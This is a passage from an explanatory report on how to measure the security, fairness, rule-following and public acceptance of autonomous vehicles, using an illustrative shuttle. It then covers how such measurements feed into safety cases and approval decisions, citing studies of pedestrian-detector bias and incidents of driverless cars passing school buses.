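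The TAID Working Group lists several checks on integrity. A developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the network after training and check before each use that it hasn't changed. This reveals later tampering with the network but not poisoned training data, since a network trained on poisoned data also keeps the same fingerprint. Records of where each piece of data came from are more useful against poisoning. The group also lists self-protection, the ability of an AI system to prevent misuse and reverse engineering, but gives no metric for it.

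### Time to detect and recover

Since no defence is complete, operators also need to know how quickly they can notice an attack and restore normal service. The TAID Working Group measures resilience by the mean time to recovery, and uses it to calculate availability:

availability = mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

If attacks put the illustrative shuttle out of service once every 1,000 hours and recovery takes 4 hours, availability is 99.6%. Availability is a suitable measure for attacks that stop the vehicle, but it can be misleading for attacks that leave it running, because a shuttle with altered software counts as available until somebody notices the change.

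For those attacks, the number of demands before the operator intervenes is more informative. Someone steps out in front of each shuttle once per 100 hours in service, so a fleet of 1,000 shuttles meets about 10 demands an hour. If altered software reaches the whole fleet, an operator that reacts after one hour exposes about 10 people, and one that reacts after 24 hours of operation exposes about 240. An operator can practise the reaction and time it, so reaction time is one of the easier security measures to obtain. The time to detection is harder to measure, because exercises include only attacks the organisers have thought of.

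### From attacks to injuries

To compare attacks with other dangers, engineers can express them in the same unit:

injuries per year = attempts per year × attack success rate × chance that a successful attack injures someone

The illustrative operator's target allows a fleet of 1,000 shuttles to strike 0.4 pedestrians a year. Suppose one successful attack in 100 injures somebody. The table uses two success rates: the rounded average from the traffic-sign study and the rate for an attacker who knows which attacks work.

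| Attempts per year on the whole fleet | Injuries per year at 7% success | Injuries per year at 100% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 10 |

Testers can measure the success rate, at least for known attacks. They can estimate the chance of injury from simulations and from how often people are nearby, although an attacker may choose the most dangerous moment. The number of attempts is usually unknown and is hard to predict from past records, because a published method or a political quarrel can multiply attempts within days. It also depends on the success rate, since people are more likely to try an attack that they know works.

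The result is therefore a range, from 1 injury in about 1,400 years to 10 a year. It is more useful to calculate how many attempts the fleet could withstand. Attacks alone would use up the whole injury target at about 570 attempts a year if 7% succeed, or at 40 a year if all succeed. An operator who does not know the number of attempts may still be able to judge whether 40 a year is plausible.

### Can security only be graded?

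Such a wide range is a reason to describe security with grades such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. On this view, any probability is invented because an attacker's choices have no stable frequency. Breier and Hou cite a study of machine-learning models in automated driving which concluded that even the effort an attack requires is too complex to express as a single value.

The view is right about the number of attempts. But grades do not remove the uncertainty, because analysts still have to guess who will attack and with what knowledge, and the grade does not show what they guessed. The five-factor method also adds up numbers and compares the total with thresholds that somebody chose. Other parts of the problem can be measured. For example, another laboratory can check the result "this sticker hid a stop sign in three of three approaches at 5 mph". It makes sense to use numbers for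 the effects of a particular attack, and grades or ranges for how likely people are to try it.

### Security updates and safety evidence

Security measures also go out of date. When somebody publishes a new attack, the operator wants to change the software quickly, but safety evidence applies only to the tested version. Troubitsyna and colleagues call this conflict the key challenge in engineering safety and security together, because safety engineers traditionally minimize changes. If the shuttle's developers changed the detector every month and repeated the full test each time, they would need 360,000 failure-free demands a year.

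Suppose the full test of an update takes three months. Without the update, one attempted attack in five succeeds, and one successful attack in 100 injures somebody. With 1,000 attempts a year, waiting for the test would lead to 0.5 injuries on average. Suppose also that an untested update has a 5% chance of doubling the fleet's ordinary rate of 0.4 injuries a year. Releasing it at once would then add 0.005 injuries on average over the same three months, so the operator should not wait. With 10 attempts a year, the two risks are equal, so the decision depends on the rate of attempted attacks, which is the number the operator is least likely to know.

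Separating the software that checks messages from the recognition function can reduce the conflict. Engineers can then update the message-checking software without changing the detector, and much of the earlier evidence remains valid. They still have to show that the update does not delay the detector's reports or block a braking command. Separation does not help when the weakness is in the detector itself, since retraining it to resist a sticker may change its outputs for any picture. Every update also needs a channel into the vehicle, and attackers have used such channels.

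Existing rules give little guidance on how to quantify security. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before a vehicle type can be approved. The Dagstuhl participants agreed that this regulation, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO 26262 all lack a clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment. Companies have therefore developed their own, differing procedures, and often keep their safety and security teams apart. The participants wanted the two teams to work together from the design stage, and called for vehicles that can cope with a temporary attack until a lasting remedy is available.

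## How can social quality be quantified?

The illustrative shuttle could meet its limit of 1 miss in 10,000 demands and resist every known attack, but still miss children more often than adults, block an ambulance or frighten people away from the crossing. Social quality covers these last three problems, and it is easier to measure as three separate questions: who is affected by the errors, whether the system follows the rules people rely on, and whether people accept it.

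### Who bears the errors?

Suppose the shuttle's recognition function misses adults at a rate of 0.8 in 10,000 demands and children at a rate of 2.8 in 10,000, and that children account for a tenth of demands. The overall miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.0 in 10,000

The shuttle meets its target exactly, although it misses children 3.5 times as often as adults. Children make up 10% of the demands, but they are 28% of the people struck if the other protections work equally well for everyone.

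Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured such gaps by running eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 real street images from four collections. Two people labelled the pedestrians' age group and gender by appearance. Of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, 591 were children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and collection.

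One likely reason the detectors miss more children than adults is that children fill fewer pixels, and detectors often miss small objects. The gap was wider at night, when the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, though the night pictures showed only about 70 children. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

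The findings on skin colour have changed. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians. Press coverage repeated the figure, including Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit*, which gives 7.52% for skin colour and 19.67% for age. In the revised paper of 2024, the age gap is still about 20 percentage points, but the skin-colour gap is only 0.44 points and in the opposite direction, with detectors missing 30.2% of light-skinned and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians. Three of the eight detectors missed light-skinned pedestrians significantly more often, and none showed a significant gap the other way.

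Other research supports the original finding that detectors perform worse on darker-skinned people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites a study in which two widely used detectors recognised light-skinned people correctly more often. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite another that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. The evidence for a gap by age is strong, while a gap by skin colour seems to depend on the detector, the pictures and the light.

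These figures are miss rates for single camera images, not for vehicles in service, which take many images and may also use lidar. Jie Zhang, a researcher on the 2023 study, expects commercial systems to have the same bias because they usually build on the same open-source software. That is plausible, but King's College London also quotes her as saying that car makers do not release the details of their detectors, so outsiders cannot check.

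Groups need not be demographic. Khoshkdahan and colleagues sorted 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture and by which joints were visible. Detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a vehicle usually are, and people with straight, parallel legs, who are usually standing still. Hiding the legs raised the miss rate more than hiding the face. For one detector, ALFNet, a hidden left ankle raised it by about 32 percentage points and a hidden nose by about 4. A parked car at the kerb hides the legs, the part of the body that most affects ALFNet's miss rate.

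### Which gap counts?

Researchers usually subtract one group's miss rate from the other's and call the result the equal opportunity difference. They could also divide one miss rate by the other. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a disadvantaged group's success rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. The table applies all three measures to the illustrative shuttle and to two of the detectors that Li and colleagues tested.

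| | Illustrative shuttle | Cascade R-CNN | PRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, adults | 0.008% | 5.1% | 44.7% |
| Miss rate, children | 0.028% | 26.6% | 61.3% |
| Difference | 0.02 points | 21.4 points | 16.6 points |
| Ratio of miss rates | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Ratio of detection rates | 99.98% | 77% | 70% |

The shuttle passes the four-fifths rule almost perfectly because it detects nearly everyone, so detection rates can hardly differ between groups. The rule suits hiring and lending, where success is far from certain, but it cannot show whether a rare error affects one group more than another. The difference between detection rates in percentage points has the same weakness. The ratio of miss rates is more informative for a safety function.

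The ratio can mislead too. PRNet is the fairest detector in the table by that measure, yet it misses more than twice as many children as the less equal Cascade R-CNN. The simplest safeguard is to replace the average with a limit for each group, so that the shuttle may miss at most 1 in 10,000 adults and at most 1 in 10,000 children. This protects the worst-off group without rewarding a developer for missing more adults.

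Separate limits make testing longer. A test of 30,000 demands without a miss supports the overall claim at 95% confidence. If only 3,000 of those demands involve children, the test supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 for them. Testers would need 300,000 demands from ordinary traffic to get 30,000 with children, so it is cheaper to stage extra demands with child-sized dummies.

A detector that misses some groups of people more often than others does not necessarily make the vehicle more dangerous to them. If the shuttle drove past the school at 10 km/h, it would need less than 3 metres to stop instead of 8, and a late detection would do less harm. Operators should therefore compare collisions and near misses, as well as miss rates, between groups.

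### Decisions that depend on who is crossing

A decision function can also treat people differently, as human drivers do, even when the recognition function has detected everyone. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians.

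Some researchers want to use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, so Yoldas and colleagues tested whether such models have similar biases. They prepared 3,157 written descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, added personal characteristics to each, and compared the model's decisions. Nothing else changed, so any difference in the decisions can only come from the added words.

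One small model, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender, 61% when it described a woman, and 10% when it described a paralysed person. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and at least 99.6% of pedestrians with any other disability description. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, though its rate differed by about half a percentage point between some religious groups.

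Models that work from pictures had a more basic fault, in that they usually failed to select stopping when it was required. Yoldas and colleagues used only pictures that the model itself had classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a car that had to stop. The models still selected stopping in a median of only 1% to 30% of cases, depending on the model. No vehicle could safely use such a decision function, however evenly it treated people. Differences between groups are also harder to interpret for these models, because real pictures differ in many ways and the model itself inferred the pedestrians' characteristics.

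These were mostly small, older models, not software from vehicles in service. The written test is still useful because a developer can apply it to any decision function that receives descriptions of people. If the illustrative shuttle's decision function needs only a person's position and speed, the developer can remove the problem by withholding all other information about the person.

### How should a planner share out risk?

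Even a planner that makes no errors distributes risk among road users. When the shuttle overtakes a cyclist, leaving the cyclist more room brings its own passengers closer to oncoming traffic.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that calculates this distribution. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each path, where

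risk = probability of a collision × harm

Harm ranges from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If the shuttle weighs 3,000 kilograms and hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 20 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 5.4 metres per second and the shuttle's by 0.14. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender, as ethics committees recommend. The Tübingen perception metric includes age because older people suffer worse injuries. Leaving age out avoids ranking people by it but makes the planner underestimate the harm to frail pedestrians.

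The planner rejects any path that exposes somebody to more than a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path exists. It ranks the rest by a cost that also includes travel time and comfort. The risk part of the cost is

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × average difference in risk + w₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − w₁ × responsibility discount

The first term favours the lowest total risk and the second favours equal shares. The third protects whoever would suffer the most harm, however unlikely that harm is, and γ adjusts this term's influence. The last gives less weight to risks faced by people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each principle counts.

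An invented example shows how the first two terms can disagree. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| Shuttle's path past the cyclist | Passengers' risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Halfway across | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Far into the other lane | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A selfish planner takes the first path, a planner that minimises total risk takes the second, and a planner that seeks equal risk takes the third. If a planner weights average risk by w₁ and the difference in risk by w₂, it switches from the second path to the third when w₂ exceeds 0.3 times w₁. Traffic data cannot show whether 0.3 is the right threshold.

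Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner, with equal weights, to a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with their planner, while the 100 highest risks to the vehicle itself were similar. The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same with both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They did not test the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the vehicle.

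The fairness of this distribution is disputed. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a published comment objecting that the principles can directly oppose each other. The overtaking example supports this objection. Each principle also gives odd results when applied alone. Under strict equality, the vehicle would choose a path with a risk of 6 for both parties over the halfway path, even though the halfway path is safer for both. If the vehicle protects whoever would suffer most, regardless of probability, it must give a one-in-a-billion chance of death priority over a one-in-ten chance of a broken leg.

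The responsibility discount is the hardest to defend. It is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of vehicles they know will stop. But a child who runs into the road after a ball breaks the same rule, and a 50% discount would halve the weight of that child's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that responsibility is complicated and that a planner has little information about people's reasons.

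Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's point of view. A driver who has an automated car in the blind spot cannot predict what it will do, so a manoeuvre with low estimated risk for the car may be risky for that driver. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that could minimise the vehicle's risk, other road users' risk, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the vehicle's risk, minimising the average raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other road users' risk gave the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the vehicle.

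These results also depend on the simulation, in which the other road users did not react and the researchers set by hand how uncertain they were about the vehicle's plans. The studies show that a planner can shift risk in a chosen direction, but they do not show that it prevents injuries.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus, which does not exist. Explicit weights still have an advantage. Every planner distributes risk somehow, and publishing a weight of 0.3 lets residents argue about it, which they can't do if it is hidden in a trained network.

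### Does the system follow the rules people rely on?

People expect vehicles to follow many rules besides not hitting anyone, such as stopping for a school bus, making way for an ambulance, and waiting without edging forward while an elderly person crosses. Researchers call these SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural).

To test whether a system keeps such a rule, somebody has to write it precisely. A group of researchers, most of them at the University of York, published a language for this in 2023. Each rule has a trigger, a response, usually a time limit, and exceptions that begin with "unless". Two rules for the illustrative shuttle might read:

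- *When* a school bus ahead shows its red lights, *then* the shuttle stays behind the bus until the lights go off.
- *When* an emergency vehicle with a siren comes up behind, *then* the shuttle clears the lane within 10 seconds.

Each rule is sensible, but on a narrow street the shuttle may be able to clear the lane only by passing the bus. A program can find such conflicts before the shuttle drives. It translates the rules into a mathematical model and searches for a sequence of events after which the system can no longer follow all of them. It also reports redundant rules, which add nothing to the others. People then have to settle the conflict, because the program cannot determine whether the children or the patient in the ambulance should come first. They could, for example, add "*unless* a school bus ahead shows its red lights, *then* the shuttle pulls over to the kerb and waits".

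The rules also provide a measure:

violation rate = times the system broke the rule ÷ times the rule applied

Software monitors can count both numbers while a system runs. Farrell and colleagues describe one that checked the distance between a robot on an overhead gantry and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. Some courtesy rules can be just as precise. In another of their case studies, a robot helping a person assemble a table should hand over a table leg only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right.

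However, a monitor inside the vehicle, like near-miss statistics from the car's own sensors, misses whatever the car fails to detect. If the recognition function does not detect the school bus, the log contains no violation, so somebody outside the vehicle has to count violations as well.

### School buses and fire engines

Cameras on school buses provided such an outside count. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and in October the road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year in August and late November. It said at least five came after Waymo had changed the software to fix the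 problem.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles by updating their software. The district reported more passes after the update. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026, when the district's count exceeded 20.

No reported pass had injured a child by then, so crash rates do not capture this problem. A count of passes does, but it cannot be converted into a violation rate because nobody has published how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. Human drivers also break this rule, and surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that they do so around 40 million times a year. Without the number of encounters for both groups, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars or human drivers break the rule more often.

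The count can still show whether a fix worked. Nineteen passes in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. Claiming at 95% confidence that an update had cut the rate by 90% would require about 20 school weeks without a pass, assuming the same amount of driving. The passes after each update show that the problem was not solved, though the updates may have had some effect.

San Francisco's fire department kept a similar record. By August 2023, it had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars obstructed its work, for instance by blocking a fire station or entering an emergency scene. That month, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine that was responding to a call, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its active fleet.

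Minutes of delay to vehicles on emergency calls would be a better measure than a simple count of incidents, which treats a car that delays an empty fire engine by ten seconds the same as one that holds up an ambulance for four minutes. Dispatch centres already record when crews set out and arrive, but they would have to establish how much of any delay a driverless car caused.

Counting violations car by car can also miss harm that a whole fleet causes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests caused delays. Waiting for confirmation is careful behavior for a single car but obstructs traffic when hundreds of cars do it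 at once. Operators therefore also need a fleet-wide limit, such as a maximum number of cars that may be stopped in one district at once.

### Do people accept it?

Researchers who study how robots move among people measure acceptance partly by recording how close the robot comes, how abruptly it changes speed, and how far people step aside. A common reference is the distance that people usually keep from acquaintances, which begins at about 1.2 metres. A shuttle that rolls to within half a metre of people on a crossing is well inside this distance. The reference is only a rough guide, because preferred distances differ between countries and people don't expect 1.2 metres in a crowded corridor.

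Researchers also ask people directly. One widely used questionnaire about robots, published in 2009, measures perceived safety with three five-point scales, including one from "anxious" to "relaxed". In a common trust questionnaire from 2000, people rate twelve statements about an automated system from 1 to 7.

The answers can be a poor guide to actual safety. In an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published in 2016, a robot led 26 people to a meeting room. It made obvious mistakes on the way with half of them. When smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 followed the robot, although they could have left by the marked exit they had come in through.

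Answers to public surveys tend to follow the news. The American Automobile Association found that 63% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in late 2017. The share rose to 73% after the crash in Tempe, although one crash is little evidence of the risk of riding in other companies' cars. The share was still about 60% in early 2025, when Waymo's injury rate was well below that of human drivers.

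Feelings are still related to danger. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite studies in which calculated risk correlated with the risk people perceived, but they also point out that the two can diverge. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may leave enough room and still frighten that driver. Fear can also become a hazard, for example if a pedestrian panics halfway across the road.

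Safety depends less on how much people trust a vehicle than on whether they trust it at the right moments, which observers can measure on the street. Suppose they record 500 encounters with the illustrative shuttle. In 400 of them the shuttle can stop and does, but 60 people still wait until it has driven on. In the other 100 it is too close to stop, and 3 people step out anyway. The rate of misplaced distrust, which delays people, is therefore 15%, and the rate of misplaced trust, which can kill them, is 3%. A campaign that raised everyone's trust would reduce misplaced distrust but increase misplaced trust, and it would still appear successful in a survey of how much people trust the shuttle.

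### Harms with measures and harms without

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest inventory of social and ethical measures. It collects 791 measures from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023, and sorts them by the kind of harm each could indicate. The right-hand column of the table is an illustration.

| Kind of harm | Measures | What it could mean for the shuttle |
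|---|---|---|
| Between people, such as loss of privacy or control | 231 | Its cameras record who visits the clinic |
| To society | 205 | It uses a lot of energy |
| Unequal access to resources and opportunities | 198 | It does not serve the poorest district |
| Demeaning or missing representation | 104 | Its training pictures contain no wheelchair users |
| Worse service for some groups | 53 | It misses more children |

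About 90% of the measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Dignity, solidarity, responsibility and four other principles account for the rest. Worse service for some groups, the category that includes group miss rates, has the fewest measures. Rismani and colleagues found none for violence that technology makes easier, or for cultural, socio-economic and political harm. All the measures of harm to society concern energy, emissions or how well people can understand a system, so they don't cover effects such as a street becoming unpleasant to walk along or bus drivers losing their jobs.

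Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them, and few papers discussed where a threshold should lie, so it is often unclear what counts as a good result. Researchers had not traced any measurement of a component to harm that users experienced. Safety engineers can compare miss rates with crashes, but people who measure the fairness of a data set usually have nothing comparable.

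Rismani and colleagues covered only AI systems without a body, so their figures do not describe research on vehicles and robots. They also searched only the computing literature, and sociologists or transport planners may have measures for some of the missing harms. Measures for vehicles probably also lack thresholds and links to real harm. The studies of pedestrian detectors, for instance, report gaps between groups but not how many injuries those gaps cause.

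Some of the missing measures would be simple to create because observers can count the harm directly. Suppose elderly people used the shuttle's crossing 40 times a day before the service began and 28 times a day afterwards, while use of a similar crossing without a shuttle did not change. The 30% drop would be direct evidence that the shuttle deters them from crossing there. Observers would not need a theory of dignity or trust to measure this, but they would have to start counting before the service opens.

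Developers can also record harms that nobody knows how to measure. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends that hazard assessments include "ethical hazards" (a term from the British standard BS 8611), meaning potential sources of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. One example is monitoring equipment that ends up being used for surveillance of workers. The white paper advises developers to identify such hazards early, because some, such as a bias hidden in training data, are hard to remove from a finished system.

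### Can social values be put on a scale?

Some critics argue that social quality can't be quantified because dignity, respect and fairness are not quantities. Nobody can say that one crossing is 1.4 times as respectful as another, or how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one humiliation. They also argue that a developer who has to report a fairness score will work on the score rather than on fairness. Research on measurement supports part of this. Rismani and colleagues cite work showing that in common fairness metrics, the idea of fairness is often confused with one particular way of calculating it.

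The critics are right about scales, but many decisions do not need one. A town that wants respectful shuttles can set rules without calculating how much respect a shuttle shows. It can forbid shuttles to sound the horn at people on the crossing or to creep forward while somebody is in front of them, and then count violations. It can also set minimum standards, such as a limit on the miss rate for every group.

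Rankings can help where even a rule is hard to write. Residents could watch the shuttle approach the crossing in three different styles and rank them by preference. But individual rankings do not always combine into a consistent group ranking. Suppose a third of the residents rank the styles A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so there is no overall favourite. If one style is unacceptable to blind pedestrians, the town can exclude it whatever the majority prefers.

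Rules and minimum levels stop helping when the shuttle cannot satisfy all of them. If it waits until the last slow walker has reached the pavement, it may hold up a bus full of people, and a lower speed outside the school makes every passenger's journey longer. Whoever chooses the waiting time or the speed is trading one value against another, even if they never state how much weight each gets. Measurements can show how many people wait, how long they wait, and how many feel hurried. The people who use the street should decide how much hurrying is acceptable to save a busload of passengers twenty seconds.

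## How do the measurements become a decision to allow a system into use?

A town deciding whether to admit the example shuttle may have miss rates for several groups of pedestrians, success rates for known attacks and a count of broken rules. To reach a yes or no, perhaps with conditions, someone has to combine these measurements and judge how far to trust them, within any limits the law sets.

### Adding scores or setting minimum levels

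A weighted sum converts each measurement into a score, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. The other method sets a minimum level for each quality and rejects any system that falls below even one of them. The table applies both methods to two invented versions of the shuttle.

| | Version A | Version B | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per 10,000 demands | 0.2 | 0.9 | At most 1 |
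| Misses per 10,000 demands that involve a child | 0.4 | 0.8 | At most 1 |
| Success rate of known attacks | 60% | 8% | At most 10% |
| Weighted score out of 100 | 78 | 63 | None |
| Meets every required level | No | Yes | |

Each score is 100 if nothing fails. A score based on misses falls to 0 at 2 misses per 10,000 demands, and a score based on attacks falls to 0 when every attack succeeds. The overall miss rate has a weight of 60%, and the other two measures have 20% each. Version A has the highest weighted score because its low miss rate offsets its poor security, but the minimum levels exclude it.

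The weighted score also depends on where each scale ends, which a town would overlook if it debated only the weights. If the score for the overall miss rate reached 0 at 10 misses per 10,000 demands instead of 2, version A would score 83 and version B 85, reversing the ranking even though the weights and measurements are the same.

Adding is easier to defend when the quantities share a unit. At the limit of 1 miss in 10,000 demands, a fleet of 1,000 shuttles strikes 0.4 pedestrians a year, so version A would strike 0.08 and version B 0.36. If one successful attack in 100 injures somebody, each attempted attack adds 0.006 injuries with version A and 0.0008 with version B. By this total, version A is safer below about 54 attempted attacks a year, and version B is safer above that. The total accounts for version A's weak security, but it depends on the number of attempts, which the operator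 probably does not know. It also leaves out harms that are not injuries, such as frightening people away from the crossing.

Minimum levels also have faults. If the town tightened the limit on attacks to 5%, neither version would pass, and the street would keep its minibus and driver, who might hit more people than version B would. The method also treats 0.2 and 0.9 misses as equally good but rejects a version with 1.01. A sensible compromise is to apply the minimum levels first and then rank the versions that pass. If none passes, the town can openly relax a limit, restrict the service to easier conditions or wait.

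A minimum level must also allow for measurement uncertainty. If version B's figure of 0.9 misses per 10,000 demands came from 9 misses in 100,000 demands, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.6 per 10,000 at 95% confidence. The test result would then be within the limit, but it would not be enough to show that version B meets the limit in service.

### Missed pedestrians and needless braking

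Some qualities of a single component conflict, such as the detector's recall and precision. The next table gives three invented settings for the shuttle, on the assumption that one miss in ten leads to a collision and one needless emergency stop in 10,000 injures a passenger.

| Setting | Misses per 10,000 demands | Needless emergency stops per 1,000 hours | Pedestrians struck in 10 million hours | Passengers injured in 10 million hours |
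|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to brake | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick to brake | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

The middle setting injures the fewest people overall. Changing to the quick setting would mean 0.5 fewer struck pedestrians and 4 more injured passengers, which is worthwhile only if a struck pedestrian counts as at least eight times as bad as an injured passenger. Someone could reasonably hold that view, because being hit by a three-tonne vehicle is usually worse than a fall, and passengers have chosen to ride. A rule that limited only missed pedestrians would push the developer towards the quick setting without anyone having made that judgement.

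Engineers can also improve the trade-off by making false alarms less harmful. For example, the shuttle can brake gently on weak evidence and hard only when the evidence grows stronger, or all passengers can sit. A developer who presents the choice of setting as unavoidable should therefore show which of these measures they have tried.

### The safety case

Even when the measurements are good, developers need to explain why anyone should believe them. They do this in a safety case, which contains claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the shuttle is safe enough for the fixed loop". Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. In the argument, developers explain why the evidence supports the claim, usually by breaking the claim into smaller ones.

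Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) set out an eight-stage process for building a safety case for an autonomous system in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The argument starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It then splits into one branch for operation inside the intended conditions and another for operation outside them, for example when fog forms halfway round a shuttle's loop.

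Developers list the hazardous scenarios that could occur within the system's intended conditions and write a "safe operating concept", which specifies what the system must do to keep those scenarios from causing harm. They then work down through the levels of the design. At each level, they must show with evidence that the design meets a requirement, pass the requirement to the level below, or do both. They also look for new hazards that the design at that level introduces.

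For the illustrative shuttle, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Requirement | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Strikes at most one pedestrian in 10 million hours | The argument from the levels below, then service records |
| Stopping for people | Fails on at most 10 in 100,000 demands | Track tests with dummies |
| Recognition function | Reports a person at least 12 metres before the crossing, with at most 6 failures in 100,000 demands | 50,000 representative demands without a failure |
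| Trained detector | Never loses a person for more than half a second after first detecting them | Recordings that the developers did not use for training |

The half second in the last row is based on the shuttle's speed and safety margin. The shuttle travels 2.8 metres in that time, which is less than its 4-metre margin.

SACE stops short of individual components. For a trained one, it refers developers to the older York guidance AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), which has six stages:

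1. Developers establish the component's role in the system and the safety requirements that the system's designers have given it.
2. They turn those requirements into ones that make sense for a trained model, covering both its performance and its robustness.
3. They specify what the data must contain, such as wheelchair users after dark, and check that it does.
4. They train the model and record why they chose its design.
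5. They test it on data that the training team has not used.
6. They install it in the system and check that it still meets its requirements there.

Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument, so a reviewer can trace a requirement on the vehicle to particular pictures and test results. The second stage is still the hardest, because, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins found, neither guide explains in detail how to write such a requirement.

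Hawkins and colleagues also require separate arguments at points where the main argument could fail unnoticed. One must show that the list of hazardous scenarios is complete enough. In Uber's case, a reviewer who asked for this argument could have noticed that the list didn't include people crossing between crosswalks.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe", so the guidance does not determine whether a system should go into service. They explain that defining this is difficult because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a person, and because new risks have to be weighed against benefits. A safety case can therefore show that the shuttle meets the town's limit, but not that the limit is right. SACE also covers only the time before release.

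### Looking for reasons to doubt

The developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so may collect only favourable evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) address this in a set of argument templates for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They ask developers and reviewers to look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold.

A defeater can contradict the claim or only weaken the support for it. Suppose the shuttle's developers claim that its detector meets the limit because it passed 50,000 staged demands. A street recording in which the detector repeatedly misses people with prams contradicts the claim. Learning that all the dummies wore bright jackets removes much of the reason to believe the claim, without showing that it is false. The developers then have to add evidence, narrow the claim or withdraw it.

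*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI whose abilities developers discover only after training. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and provides templates for combining them. A claim may be that the system has a certain property, stays within a limit, or can or cannot do something. An argument may, for example, compare the system with an existing one or estimate its risk. The seven families of evidence include experiments, expert judgement, formal proof and data from operation.

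Lee and colleagues also describe four recurring problems and a pattern of argument for each: finding unexpected behaviour through evaluation, judging added risk when nobody knows the right answers, keeping the safety case valid after updates, and deciding against a risk threshold. They wrote mainly about generative AI, and their case study is a government system that assesses tenders, so it provides no evidence that the patterns work for vehicles. Updates are a problem for vehicles too. If the shuttle's operator buys its detector from a software firm that can change it remotely, the safety case may describe a version the vehicle no longer uses.

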